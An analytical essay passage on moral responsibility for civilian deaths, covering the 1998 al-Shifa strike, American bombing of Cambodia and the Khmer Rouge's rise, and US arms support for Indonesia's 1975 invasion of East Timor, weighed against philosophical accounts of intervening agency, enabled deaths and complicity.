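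According to Chomsky, al-Shifa had produced half of Sudan's pharmaceutical supplies. In 2001 he suggested that the toll of the attack on al-Shifa might be comparable to the toll of the 11 September attacks. Answering a critic in *We are all complicit* (2006), he denied having drawn an equivalence and cited the German ambassador to Sudan, who had put the deaths at several tens of thousands and called that figure a reasonable guess. Nobody seems to have measured the change in mortality, so the deaths may have been far fewer.

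Harris objected in *The End of Faith* (2004) that Chomsky had left out each side's intentions. He argued that the hijackers wanted to kill as many people as possible, while the Clinton administration wanted to destroy a chemical weapons plant, not to kill Sudanese children. In an email exchange he published in 2015, Harris wrote that in ethics intentions are "(nearly) the whole story", partly because they tell us what someone will do next. On his view, people who set out to kill civilians will try again if they fail, while people who destroy a medicine factory by mistake can be expected to stop once they find out.

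Chomsky replied that he had dealt with intentions all along. He argued that almost every government, even the worst, professes good intentions, so such claims tell us little. In his view, Clinton had struck in retaliation, without credible evidence and knowing that many people would die, and had not cared, much as we don't care about the ants we step on. He thought this arguably worse than murder, since a murderer at least recognises that his victim is human.

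Harris contrasts harming someone on purpose with harming them by accident, but Chomsky was describing a third case, in which someone expects the harm and goes ahead anyway. Chomsky needed to show that Clinton's officials expected the deaths, and that is far from clear. They at first denied that the factory made ordinary medicines, which suggests they had not found out what anyone in Khartoum could have told them. The deaths were still foreseeable, even if no one foresaw them. The charge of indifference to life is also hard to reconcile with another decision that week. The American commission on the September 11 attacks found that Clinton had removed a Sudanese tannery from the list of targets because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people.

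Intention matters when we judge the people involved, and I would rather live under Harris's mistaken bomber than under the hijackers. But that has no bearing on what the bomber owes once he learns of the mistake. Chomsky noted that Human Rights Watch warned of a "terrible crisis" soon after the attack, when medicines could still have reached people who needed them. After that, American officials could not plead ignorance. The United States did not rebuild the factory or compensate its owner, and American courts dismissed his claim.

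## The bombing of Cambodia and the rise of the Khmer Rouge

American guns and aircraft caused most of the disputed deaths in the Mekong Delta. In neighbouring Cambodia, the United States is held responsible by critics not only for the people its bombs killed but also for the much larger number its enemies killed after the bombing ended. American aircraft attacked targets in Cambodia from 1965 to 1973. In April 1975 the Khmer Rouge, a Cambodian communist movement under Pol Pot, won a civil war there, and their rule caused about 1.7 million deaths before Vietnam overthrew them in 1979.

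The deaths under American bombs, the growth of the Khmer Rouge, and the killings of 1975 to 1979 involved different people, who acted at different times and could foresee different consequences. Blame for one therefore does not automatically carry over to the others, though arguments about Cambodia tend to treat the three together.

### Deaths under American bombs

Prince Norodom Sihanouk, who ruled Cambodia until 1970, called his country neutral but let the Vietnamese communists keep bases along the border and bring in weapons through the port of Sihanoukville. The communists attacked South Vietnam from these bases, which Americans called sanctuaries. Under President Johnson, American aircraft flew 2,565 small-scale missions over Cambodia between 1965 and 1968. In March 1969 President Nixon began Operation Menu, a secret campaign that sent B-52 heavy bombers against the sanctuaries. A year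 later General Lon Nol overthrew Sihanouk and sided with the United States, and the bombing spread inland.

On 9 December 1970 Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he wanted no limit on distance or budget. Kissinger passed on the order as "Anything that flies on anything that moves". *Roots of U.S. Troubles in Afghanistan* (Kiernan and Owen, 2010) points out that until then American rules had kept strikes within 30 miles of the Vietnamese border and B-52s at least a kilometre from any village. The heaviest bombing came between January 1973 and August, when Congress forced a halt. During those months the Khmer Rouge were advancing on the capital, Phnom Penh, and the B-52s struck the crowded countryside around it.

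The air force's strike records show that its aircraft hit 113,716 sites in Cambodia between 1970 and 1973. About a tenth of the entries list the target as "Unknown" or leave it blank. A blank may mean only that a clerk didn't fill in the field, but "Unknown" is harder to explain as a clerical lapse. As in the Delta, an airman who does not know what he is bombing cannot claim that he aimed at a military target and hit people nearby by accident. Kiernan and Owen see a long-term trend towards indiscriminate bombing, but their yearly figures support this only in part. The share of sites with unknown or unrecorded targets fell from about a sixth in 1970 to 6 per cent in 1971, despite Nixon's order, and was 9 per cent in 1973.

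A mistaken figure for the tonnage of bombs dropped on Cambodia is still in circulation. In 2006 Kiernan and Owen calculated that American aircraft had dropped 2.7 million tons, more than the United States dropped in the Second World War. The anthropologist Holly High then re-examined the original files with computer scientists and found that one of the databases had an extra zero on every bomb load. In 2010 Kiernan and Owen cut their total to about 500,000 tons, close to the 539,000 that Kiernan had published in 1989.

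Owen and Kiernan (2015), in *Making More Enemies than We Kill?*, still could not see why an extra zero would inflate the total tonnage about fivefold instead of tenfold. A likely reason is that High found the error in only one of two databases. If half the true tonnage came from that database, the total would be five and a half times the true figure, which is almost exactly what happened. The lower figure still equals the tonnage of all the bombs the United States dropped in the Pacific during the Second World War. Quillette's *Kissinger and Cambodia* criticized writers for still using the higher figure when Kissinger died in 2023.

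Estimates of how many people American bombing killed differ less than the dispute over them suggests. Kiernan puts the number between 50,000 and 150,000. According to Tufts University's *Cambodia*, Kissinger cited an estimate of 50,000 from the Pentagon's historical office, which is the low end of Kiernan's range. The demographer Patrick Heuveline's estimate of 150,000 to 300,000 covers violent deaths on all sides from 1970 to 1975, and people who say that American bombs killed "hundreds of thousands" have often mistaken a figure like this for the toll of the bombing alone. But surveys may undercount bombing deaths, because a bomb can kill a whole family and leave nobody to report it. The Khmer Rouge also killed many people in some of the districts that the Americans had bombed.

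Officials foresaw some of these deaths from the start. *Deaths that will haunt Kissinger* (1979), a New Zealand newspaper article, reported that the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in April 1969 that several thousand peasants lived in the B-52 target areas and that some would inevitably be casualties. Peter Rodman, a former aide to Kissinger, replied that the Chiefs had left out the border areas with many civilians and had called the danger in the rest "minimal". The Chiefs had examined fifteen base areas, and the B-52s attacked six. Both accounts can be true, because a planner may think the danger to a few thousand people is small and still expect some of them to be hurt. In September 1970 an intelligence report warned that many of the "training camps" Lon Nol's army wanted bombed were political meetings in village halls and pagodas. By 1973, when the bombing targeted the countryside around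 the capital, nobody could have expected few civilian deaths.

### How the Khmer Rouge grew

According to Kiernan and Owen, the Khmer Rouge had fewer than 10,000 armed members in 1969 and more than 200,000, including militia, in 1973. In a later article they put the starting number at "possibly one thousand". The movement therefore grew at least twentyfold and perhaps two hundredfold. No one disputes that it grew very fast during the years of heavy bombing.

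There is direct evidence that the Khmer Rouge used the bombing to recruit. On 2 May 1973 the CIA reported that communists south of Phnom Penh were using B-52 damage as the main theme of their propaganda. Chhit Do, a former Khmer Rouge officer, later told the journalist Bruce Palling that after a raid his comrades took people to see the craters, and that when bombs killed children, their fathers would be "all for the Khmer Rouge". These accounts describe how the recruiters worked, but not how many people joined as a result.

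The Khmer Rouge's rise had other causes. The group had taken up arms against Sihanouk in January 1968, over a year before the B-52 bombing began. Many peasants revered Sihanouk almost as a god, and on 23 March 1970, days after his overthrow, he called on Cambodians to go into the jungle and fight. The Vietnamese communists, who had held the Khmer Rouge back while Sihanouk was useful to them, now overran province after province and trained a Khmer Rouge army. An essayist in Quillette thinks Sihanouk's appeal and the Vietnamese intervention mattered far more than the bombing, and cites the historian David Chandler's view that the bombing of 1973 delayed a Khmer Rouge victory. But the bombing could have held off an army outside Phnom Penh for a season while driving people elsewhere to join it.

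Comparing bombed districts with unbombed ones will not settle whether bombing strengthens insurgents, because air forces bomb places where insurgents are already strong. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a way around this problem for South Vietnam. The American command had used a computer to give hamlets a security score from 1 to 5, based on 169 questions. The computer rounded the score to a whole number before printing it, and planners considered the printed number, among other things, when they assigned air strikes. A hamlet scoring 3.49 would appear as a 3 and one scoring 3.51 as a 4, although the two were practically alike. Aircraft were significantly more likely to bomb hamlets just below a threshold, so Dell and Querubin could compare these with hamlets just above it, almost as if the strikes had been assigned at random.

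A trial period in 1969 serves as a check. The command calculated scores then but did not circulate them, and falling below a threshold made no difference. Once planners had the scores, the bombing strengthened the guerrillas. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the chance that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, when the average chance was 38 per cent. It also raised the chance of a guerrilla attack by 9 points and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points.

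This evidence from South Vietnam is better than any we have for Cambodia, but the guerrillas in South Vietnam were long established, while the Khmer Rouge were few in 1969. The study also measures what happened around particular hamlets, so it cannot show whether bombing lost a war or delayed a defeat. Bombardment can also reduce insurgent attacks, as the political scientist Jason Lyall found in Chechen villages that Russian forces had shelled. The South Vietnamese result makes Chhit Do's account more believable, but it does not show how much of the Khmer Rouge's growth the bombing caused.

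Officials could not have read this study in 1969, but they had heard its argument from sceptics, who warned during the war that hitting civilians would turn people into insurgents. By December 1970 the American military had compared the air strikes to poking a beehive with a stick in its own assessments. In May 1973 a CIA report described the effect on the ground, and the bombing continued for another three and a half months. Most of the Khmer Rouge's growth had already happened by the time of the report, however, so the report cannot show what Nixon expected when he sent the first B-52s.

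### Shawcross's charge and the replies

The British journalist William Shawcross made the best-known case against American policy in *Sideshow: Kissinger, Nixon and the Destruction of Cambodia* (1979). He argued that the raids of 1969 drove the Vietnamese communists deeper into Cambodia and upset Sihanouk's balance between the two sides, and that Washington, by supporting Lon Nol, then prolonged a war that gave power to "a little group of zealots sustained by Manichean fear". Shawcross thought that in 1970 Washington could instead have pressed for Sihanouk's return or made Lon Nol try to stay neutral. He admitted that North Vietnam would probably have dominated the result, but thought Cambodia would have escaped five years of war.

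Kissinger denied that he had any such choice. He argued that if Hanoi had controlled Cambodia, it could have attacked South Vietnam along the whole border, and American troops could not have left without a collapse. He also wrote that a statesman must be judged by the catastrophe he averts. This justification holds only if the danger was as great and as urgent as he said. Kissinger weakened his claim of urgency when he revised his memoirs. The proofs contained a memorandum stating that the invasion of the sanctuaries by American and South Vietnamese troops, which began on 30 April 1970, had been in preparation for several weeks. In the published book he replaced it with a claim that nobody had considered attacking the sanctuaries before 21 April.

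Rodman wrote the most detailed reply to Shawcross, *Sideswipe*, after going through the government documents that Shawcross had used. He found that Shawcross had mistakenly written that B-52s bombed Base Area 704, where there were many civilians, when the target was the thinly populated Base Area 740. A Pentagon paper had misprinted the number, and Shawcross corrected the error in later editions.

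Rodman also showed that in January 1968 Sihanouk had told an American envoy, Chester Bowles, that he would not object if American forces pursued the Vietnamese communists in unpopulated parts of Cambodia. Shawcross had a summary of this conversation and did not quote it, which is a serious omission. But permission to pursue retreating soldiers does not cover fourteen months of B-52 raids. In March 1969 Sihanouk said publicly that he would oppose bombing under any pretext, and in May he said that it did not concern him unless Cambodians died. At most, his consent covers the early raids on the border. Lon Nol welcomed the later bombing, but as a general who had taken power in a coup, he could hardly give up villagers' claims on their behalf.

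There is little evidence for Shawcross's claim that the 1969 raids pushed the Vietnamese deeper into Cambodia. General Abrams, the American commander, agreed with the claim when a senator asked him about it, but a Pentagon memorandum from that November describes the communists spreading their supplies out near the existing bases. Shawcross later retreated to the claim that even a move of a few miles had been enough to upset Cambodian politics.

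Rodman's case is much stronger on 1970. He complains that *Sideshow* almost leaves out the North Vietnamese offensive of that April. By 18 April, twelve days before the American and South Vietnamese invasion, a New York Times map showed North Vietnamese troops holding a third of Cambodia. Kissinger had proposed on 4 April that both sides guarantee Cambodia's neutrality, but Hanoi's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, refused and insisted on overthrowing the new government. The Khmer Rouge also made their own choices, and in 1978 they explained that they had refused a ceasefire in 1972–73 because the revolution would have collapsed if they had accepted.

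Shawcross suggested that the punishment the Khmer Rouge suffered in the war helps explain their savagery. Kissinger called it obscene to say that the bombing could "explain or justify" the massacres, but an explanation of a crime can be correct without excusing anybody. The dates are a problem for Shawcross's explanation, however. The American diplomat Kenneth Quinn interviewed refugees and found that the Khmer Rouge were already forcing people into collective farms, and attacking religion and the family, in some areas in late 1971. François Ponchaud, a French priest who lived through the takeover, thought that emptying Phnom Penh followed a practice the guerrillas had used in captured towns since 1972. Both accounts suggest that the Khmer Rouge acted more from doctrine than from revenge, though they do not explain how people with that doctrine came to win.

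Quinn's interviews took place in 1973 and 1974, as the bombing was ending or after it had stopped. As late as 13 April 1975, the New York Times ran a headline predicting a better life for most people in Indochina without the Americans. Western writers disputed the scale of the killing while it was happening, and Chomsky's part in that dispute is still controversial. It would be unfair to say Nixon could have foreseen in 1969 what many well-informed people failed to foresee six years later.

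Rodman thought no moral logic could blame mass murderers' crimes on "those who struggled to prevent their coming into power". But people can make something more likely while trying to prevent it, as doctors did for centuries when they bled feverish patients. The policy's defenders also cannot say both that it was worth the harm it did because a Khmer Rouge victory would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could have expected a catastrophe. To the extent that officials feared what the Khmer Rouge would do, they had reason to worry about helping them recruit. It is safer to argue that in 1969 and 1970 officials feared Hanoi and scarcely thought about the Khmer Rouge, which is probably true.

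### Gewirth's principle of the intervening action

A defender could grant that the bombing helped the Khmer Rouge and still deny American responsibility for the killings, because the killers chose freely. The philosopher Alan Gewirth gave a precise version of this kind of reply in 1981. In his example, retold in Pomona College's course notes *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that the son must refuse and that he is not responsible for the deaths in the city. He did not think that merely foreseeing the deaths, or letting people die rather than killing them, was enough to clear the son of responsibility.

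Gewirth relied instead on what he called the principle of the intervening action. Suppose that A's act or omission is causally connected to a harm that C suffers. Under this principle, an intervening act by another person, B, removes A's moral responsibility for the harm if B knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth's reason was that B's act is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

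In Cambodia, A is the American government, B is the Khmer Rouge leadership, and C is the people who died between 1975 and 1979. Pol Pot and his colleagues knew what they were doing, intended the executions, and were at least reckless about the other deaths, so on Gewirth's wording the United States is not responsible for any of them. The principle does not excuse the United States for the people its bombs killed, since no one else's choice came between the bombing and their deaths. It also applies poorly to the growth of the Khmer Rouge. A father who joined them after a raid killed his child was an intervening agent, but he probably did not intend mass murder and may have had no reason to expect it.

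Gewirth's wording covers actions as well as refusals, but his example persuades us because the son refuses to commit a murder that the terrorists demand by threatening more murders. If their threat could make him responsible for the city, anyone wicked enough could dictate other people's duties, which is much the same worry Anscombe had about treating refusals like acts. Nixon was not refusing a blackmailer's demand to commit a wrong. The son's refusal also gives the terrorists nothing new, since they already have the explosives. But if Kiernan and Owen are right, the bombing gave the Khmer Rouge recruits they would not otherwise have had.

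Applied to harmful acts, the principle excuses too many people. If a dealer sells a rifle to a man who has announced that he will shoot his wife, the principle implies that the dealer is not responsible for the killing, because the husband intends it. The point about sufficient conditions does not solve this problem, because the husband's decision was not sufficient without a rifle, and Pol Pot's orders were not sufficient without an army to carry them out.

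Gewirth's defenders could restrict the principle to people who act rightly. Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) describes someone who defends himself although he knows that his frustrated attacker will turn on weaker victims. Most people would blame the attacker alone for the harm to those victims. If the bombing was a rightful defence against North Vietnamese bases, its supporters could claim the same protection, but they would first have to show that it was right without relying on the principle. Hurka also thinks the objection that a war will spread violence is stronger against third parties who intervene than against a country under attack, and the United States was a third party.

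In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg (2023) argues that a person can be responsible for what someone else freely chooses to do. He imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead and tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide on revenge and kill Mouzone, and Omar does. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy as if he had fired a gun with the same chance of success, and that Omar is fully blameworthy too. This seems right about Stringer, who wanted the death, but Nixon wanted the Khmer Rouge to lose. Blomberg allows that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrong can be blameworthy, though less than fully, and a fair critic could charge Nixon with no more than that over the later killings.

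### The burglar and the squatters

In deciding whether a careless person must pay for harm that someone else then chose to do, English judges have considered how likely the second person's act was. Dobos compares two such decisions in *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences*. In Stansbie v Troman, a decorator left a house unlocked, a burglar robbed it, and the court made the decorator pay for the losses. In Lamb v Camden, council workers broke a water main, and the water damaged a Hampstead house so badly that the tenant had to leave. Squatters then moved in and tore out the panelling and central heating. The court held the council not liable for what the squatters did, because squatting was unexpected in that part of Hampstead. Lord Justice Oliver thought the squatting was foreseeable as a possibility but not reasonably foreseeable.

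The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the decision against the decorator by arguing that wrongdoers commonly exploit such opportunities. Insurgents commonly exploit the anger of people whose homes an enemy has bombed, so by this standard the growth of the Khmer Rouge resembles the burglary. The winners of a civil war much more rarely murder a large part of the population, so the Khmer Rouge's mass killings, seen from 1969, resemble the squatters' case.

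These cases are only a limited guide to war. The decorator had charge of the house, while Nixon had given Cambodian villagers no comparable undertaking. More importantly, a court deciding whether something was likely does not consider how bad it would be. A government should not ignore a small chance of mass murder, even though a council may reasonably ignore a small chance of squatters.

Dobos leans towards discounting harms that result from other people's reactions. He thinks that people facing mass murder are entitled to rebel even if they expect a frightened dictator abroad to start killing his own subjects, and he finds no wholly persuasive reason to hold states that rescue such people to a stricter rule. Even if this argument is sound, it hardly covers Cambodia, because the bombing was not a rescue. Emory Swank, the American ambassador to Lon Nol's government, recalled that the bombing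 had given the American programme in Vietnam more time, and thought that Americans owed the Cambodians "some measure of gratitude".

### What enabled deaths should weigh

Judging whether the bombing of Cambodia was proportionate requires deciding how much weight, if any, to give enabled deaths, which other people cause but which would not have happened without the bombing. Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, examines three answers: no weight, partial weight and full weight.

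If enabled deaths have no weight, a state may enable millions of them for the most trivial just aim. Bazargan adds that if we could save ten innocent people either by killing one innocent person or by enabling the deaths of a million, we would have to enable the million deaths, since they would not count. Hurka also rejects this extreme position, pointing out that it implies NATO would have done nothing wrong by challenging the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, even if it had known that nuclear war would follow.

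The philosopher Jeff McMahan has defended full weight, the view that a death counts no less when someone else did the killing. This does not make the enabler as guilty as the killer, because the killer intended the death and the enabler only foresaw it. Nor does it reduce the killer's responsibility. Bazargan also rejects the fixed-sum view of responsibility, but he objects that full weight would condemn too many wars. If the Allies had to count everyone the Germans killed in fighting them, even the war against Nazi Germany might fail the test. A pacifist would accept that conclusion, but most other people will suspect that the deaths have been counted wrongly.

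Partial weight is closest to common sense. Hurka left the question open in 2005, saying that he could find no decisive argument for any one view, although Bazargan attributes partial weight to him. In one of several versions of partial weight that Hurka sketched, we discount a harm when the victim brought it on himself, or when the other person's choice merely increased the damage our act was already doing, as when a government fails to repair the waterworks that bombs have wrecked. We do not discount a harm that comes from a new process someone else has started. The Khmer Rouge's killings were a new process, so on this version we would count them in full.

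Bazargan objects to applying the same discount everywhere. He argues that an occupying army governs the people under its control and must protect them, so if its presence sets off a terror campaign, it should count the victims as heavily as the people it kills by accident. He compares such an army to a police force that frees one murderer in the hope that she will kill a worse one. But he explicitly keeps the discount for a state that only bombs, because it has not taken over the government. That describes what the United States did in Cambodia, apart from the two-month invasion of 1970.

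An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a government is considering a bombing campaign that will directly kill 50,000 civilians. It expects the campaign to raise the chance that a murderous movement takes power from 10 to 30 per cent, and believes such a regime would kill a million people. The expected number of enabled deaths is 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 200,000. The government multiplies this by the weight it gives to enabled deaths and adds the 50,000 direct deaths.

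| Weight given to enabled deaths | Direct deaths | Enabled deaths as counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| One half | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |

The same campaign could therefore be proportionate on one view and grossly disproportionate on another. The rise in the regime's chance of taking power matters as much as the weight given to enabled deaths. If the rise were only 2 percentage points, the totals would be 50,000 at zero weight, 60,000 at half weight and 70,000 at full weight, and the philosophical dispute would hardly affect the decision. Enabled deaths count for as much as direct ones once the rise reaches 10 points at half weight, or 5 points at full weight. Nobody knows the actual rise for Cambodia, and it probably differed between the raids of 1969 and those of 1973.

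If Chandler is right that the bombing of 1973 held the Khmer Rouge off, it may even have lowered their chance of winning for a while, and a defender could legitimately count the lives this might have saved in the bombing's favor. Hurka observes that we seem to count the distant benefits of a war in full, even when they depend on other people's decisions. But a defender who fully counts the murders that the bombing might have prevented cannot easily give no weight to the murders that it made more likely.

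The same test applies to Hanoi. After March 1970 the North Vietnamese army conquered territory in which the Khmer Rouge could rule, and trained and helped arm their troops. This probably raised the Khmer Rouge's chance of winning by more than American bombs did, and Hanoi intended it to. The Vietnamese were also better placed than the Americans to learn what the Khmer Rouge were like, since the two forces worked in the same districts and had begun to fight each other well before 1975. Vietnam's invasion ended the Khmer Rouge's killings in 1979, but that was a separate decision nearly nine years later, and it does not change what Hanoi could have foreseen when it helped arm them.

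## East Timor and the arming of an ally that invaded

North Vietnam helped arm the Khmer Rouge but did not order their killings, and the United States had a similar connection with the Indonesian army. On 7 December 1975 that army invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony of about 650,000 people, with mostly American equipment. It stayed for 24 years, and roughly 100,000 people or more died because of the conflict. What American officials could foresee is less open to dispute than in Cambodia, because Indonesia's president had asked for their understanding the day before the invasion.

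### What Ford and Kissinger said and knew

Portugal began to give up its colonies after a revolution in April 1974. In East Timor, the eastern half of an island north of Australia, the strongest party was Fretilin, a left-leaning independence movement that won 55 per cent of the vote in local elections in July 1975. A rival party, the UDT, staged a coup that August. Fretilin defeated it in a short civil war and by September controlled nearly the whole territory. Suharto, the anti-communist general who ruled Indonesia, wanted to annex the colony, and in October his special forces began secretly crossing the border. Fretilin declared independence on 28 November.

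Eight days later President Gerald Ford and Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, stopped in Jakarta on their way home from China. *Ford and Kissinger Gave Green Light to Indonesia's Invasion of East Timor* (Burr and Evans, 2001) contains the full record of the meeting. During a conversation about guerrillas in Thailand and Malaysia, Suharto asked for understanding "if we deem it necessary to take rapid or drastic action". Ford replied, "We will understand and will not press you on the issue." Kissinger warned that using American weapons "could create problems", then added that it depended on "how we construe it", as self-defence or as a foreign operation. He asked whether Suharto expected a long guerrilla war, and Suharto said there would probably be a small one. Kissinger told him it was important to succeed quickly, and that officials could influence the reaction in America if whatever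 happened came after Ford's return.

Kissinger said in 1995 that nobody had discussed Timor with him in Indonesia, and in 1999 that he had heard of the plan to invade at the airport. The record of the meeting contradicts him. Nobody there used the word "invasion", but someone asked about a guerrilla war, and there was no reason to ask unless one was expected.

American officials had known of Suharto's intentions for about a year. According to *A Quarter Century of U.S. Support for Occupation* (Simpson, 2005), an Indonesian general sounded them out in December 1974 about taking over East Timor. In March 1975 Kissinger approved "a policy of silence" recommended by the ambassador, David Newsom, who argued that the United States had "considerable interests in Indonesia and none in Timor". A cable that reached Kissinger just before the Jakarta visit reported that Suharto had decided on a major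 intervention between 6 and 8 December.

So officials foresaw the invasion, but it is less clear whether they foresaw mass death. One of Suharto's generals predicted that the operation would be over in three weeks. But in March the American consul in Surabaya had reported that Indonesia could not draw on any sympathy among the Timorese, and that fighting there "would tax the capabilities of the best armed forces in the world". The invasion came seven months after the fall of Saigon, and American officials knew from Vietnam what happens when an army fights guerrillas among a hostile rural population, though famine was harder to predict.

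The invasion's fiftieth anniversary, in 2025, seems to have brought no important new American records. The National Security Archive's *The Kissinger Tapes* (2026) announced a 620-page selection of Kissinger's secretly recorded telephone calls, but they stop in mid-1974, the year before the invasion. Indonesia's files may stay closed for some time, since its president, Prabowo Subianto, has a long record of deployment in East Timor, according to Inside Indonesia's *Indonesia and Timor-Leste living together* (2025).

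### The American share of the weapons

Five days after the invasion, National Security Council staff listed the equipment Indonesia had used and found that the United States had supplied virtually all of it. Indonesia shelled the coast from American-supplied destroyer escorts, landed marines in American landing craft, and used American transport planes to drop paratroops on the capital, Dili, and to strafe it. George Aldrich, a State Department lawyer, later told Congress that the Indonesians "were armed roughly 90 percent with our equipment". According to the encyclopedia article *Indonesian invasion of East Timor*, he added that his department had known little about the fighting and that "maybe we did not want to know very much". That ignorance is hardly an excuse if a government is responsible for what it chooses not to find out.

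US law allowed Indonesia to use American weapons only in self-defence. When Kissinger's staff wrote a memo recommending a cut-off, he scolded them because word might leak that he had overruled them and broken the law. The State Department quietly held up new sales while it reviewed whether Indonesia had broken its agreement. Burr and Evans found that the United States kept delivering equipment already on order and made four new offers during the six-month review, including spare parts for the OV-10 Bronco, an aircraft built for fighting guerrillas. In June 1976 an adviser remarked that normal relations had resumed, and Kissinger replied, "Illegally and beautifully." It is unclear whether he meant the arms sales, his handling of Congress or the invasion.

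Arms supplies continued under President Carter. In May 1978, as Indonesia prepared a large bombing campaign, Carter approved the sale of sixteen A-4 jets and asked how Indonesia meant to use them, "in particular in East Timor". The question suggests that he knew the answer might be bad. A year earlier James Dunn, a former Australian consul in the colony, had reported that Indonesian forces had killed between 50,000 and 100,000 civilians. The American embassy called this exaggerated, and as a count of killings it probably was. But the embassy also claimed, without citing evidence, that conditions had improved thanks to "Indonesian restraint". Few Americans would have known enough to doubt this, since their newspapers wrote far more about Cambodia.

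### How many people died

Estimates of the dead ranged from 40,000 to more than 200,000 until East Timor's truth commission (CAVR) gathered new evidence between 2002 and 2005. It took statements from thousands of witnesses, asked 1,396 randomly chosen households which relatives had died and how, and recorded about 319,000 graves. From these sources, Silva and Ball (2005), in *The Profile of Human Rights Violations in Timor-Leste, 1974 to 1999*, estimated that 18,600 (±1,000) civilians were killed and that 84,200 (±11,000) more people died of hunger and illness than would have died in peacetime. They regard the total of 102,800 (±12,000) as a minimum.

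The estimate of the killings comes from comparing the witness statements with the graveyard records. Suppose one list has 500 names, another has 400, and 100 names are on both. The first list includes a quarter of the people on the second, so if it also includes a quarter of everyone who died, about 2,000 people died. This method gives too low a figure if people missing from one list tend to be missing from the other.

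Silva and Ball used the household survey to estimate deaths from hunger and illness. It implied 143,700 such deaths from 1975 to 1999, from which they subtracted the number expected at the death rate of 1972 to 1974. That peacetime rate was only 3.1 per thousand people a year, when the regional average was 12 to 14, probably because few relatives were left to report deaths from so long ago. A baseline that is too low makes some ordinary deaths of later years look like deaths from the war. But Silva and Ball think the undercounting of wartime deaths matters more, because when a whole family starved, nobody was left to report it. A model that tries to correct for lost memories gives 103,000 deaths from hunger and illness, or 183,300 at the improbable upper end. Newspapers reported 183,000 as a minimum, and CAVR had to correct them.

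The commission also recorded that witnesses attributed 57.6 per cent of reported killings to the Indonesian army and police, 32.3 per cent to Timorese who worked for them, and 29.6 per cent to the resistance. The shares total more than 100 per cent because some killings involved more than one group. In 1975 Fretilin accounted for 49 per cent of reported killings and disappearances, apparently mostly during the civil war before the invasion. Neither Suharto's army nor its suppliers committed those murders, though Indonesian propaganda had helped turn the two Timorese parties against each other.

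Most of the dead starved or fell ill, and the Indonesian army was also largely responsible for that. Inside Indonesia's *Overwhelming data makes the East Timor report rock solid* notes that there was no drought. According to the commission, the army tried to starve people who had fled to the mountains into surrendering, then restricted their movements so that they continued to starve. Hunger used to force a surrender is a means, so Suharto's commanders could not call these deaths a side effect. The Associated Press' *Report says Jakarta's takeover of East Timor aided by US arms* (2006) quotes the commission's finding that American-supplied aircraft played a crucial part in the offensives of the late 1970s. American weapons may have contributed to more deaths under Carter than under Ford, though Ford's conversation in Jakarta is more famous.

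### Complicity and making a difference

A person is complicit if they knowingly contribute to another person's wrong. International law has its own rule on aiding another state's wrong, which mattered in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contribution, particularly whether the help must make a difference.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, however little their own part changes the result. He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. If each airman answered only for the difference he made, nobody would answer for Dresden. Kutz's principle applies to Kissinger's conduct on 6 December 1975, when he discussed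 the timing of the invasion with Suharto and promised to keep people quiet at home. It applies less clearly to the officials who had sold Indonesia rifles in earlier years to strengthen an ally, since they had no invasion in mind.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that someone can be complicit in a wrong by knowingly helping, without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. The help must be something that could have been essential, meaning that the wrong would have depended on it in at least some of the ways it might have come about. Someone who only approves of a crime afterwards condones it, which is a different fault. On their account, supplying the weapons counts against Washington even if Ford privately regretted the invasion, and he is more to blame the more he shared Suharto's aim.

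American approval may itself have contributed to the invasion. Suharto had held back in September partly because he feared the West's reaction. *US approved 1975 Indonesian invasion of East Timor* (Gaglioti, 2001) quotes a State Department briefing paper, written two weeks before the meeting, that described the legal limit on American weapons as "a restraining factor". If that was correct, Ford and Kissinger removed a restraint that was working. The World Socialist Web Site (2006) quotes the truth commission's conclusion that the United States "had the power and influence to prevent" the intervention.

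There is some evidence that an American refusal might not have stopped the invasion. ETAN's *President Ford in the CAVR report*, from a group that campaigned for East Timor, notes that Suharto ignored the request to wait until Ford was back in Washington. If he would not delay the attack by a few days, he might not have cancelled it either. Still, a firm refusal would probably have postponed the invasion and might have prevented it, and neither theory of complicity requires more than that.

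American diplomats also helped Indonesia. The United States voted for the first Security Council resolution calling on Indonesia to withdraw, then abstained on the next. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, its ambassador to the United Nations, wrote in his memoirs that the State Department wanted the UN to prove "utterly ineffective" and that he had carried out the task "with no inconsiderable success". Chomsky often cites this passage, which the British writer Oliver Kamm took as self-mockery. The tone may well be ironic, but Moynihan was still describing his instructions.

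### Whether Suharto wronged his supplier

Bazargan-Forward (2016), who earlier wrote about enabled deaths under the name Bazargan, asks in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* whether an intervening agent's choice makes that agent's own act worse. Most writers ask instead whether it makes the first actor less responsible.

In the main example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal uses it to wreck someone's property. If the vandal escapes, the owners may demand compensation from the worker. He could not make the vandal take the bulldozer, but by taking it she made him answerable for the damage. She therefore wrongs both the owners and the worker, whose mistake she used for a purpose he rejects.

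This makes the vandal more blameworthy, but the worker still owes the owners exactly what he owed before. Likewise, a supplier cannot use the argument to shift blame onto an ally. At most it gains a complaint against the ally, and only if it rejected what the ally did. Indonesia had agreed to use American weapons only in self-defence. If Ford had insisted on that condition, he could have complained that Suharto had made the United States a party to a conquest, but he told Suharto that he would understand.

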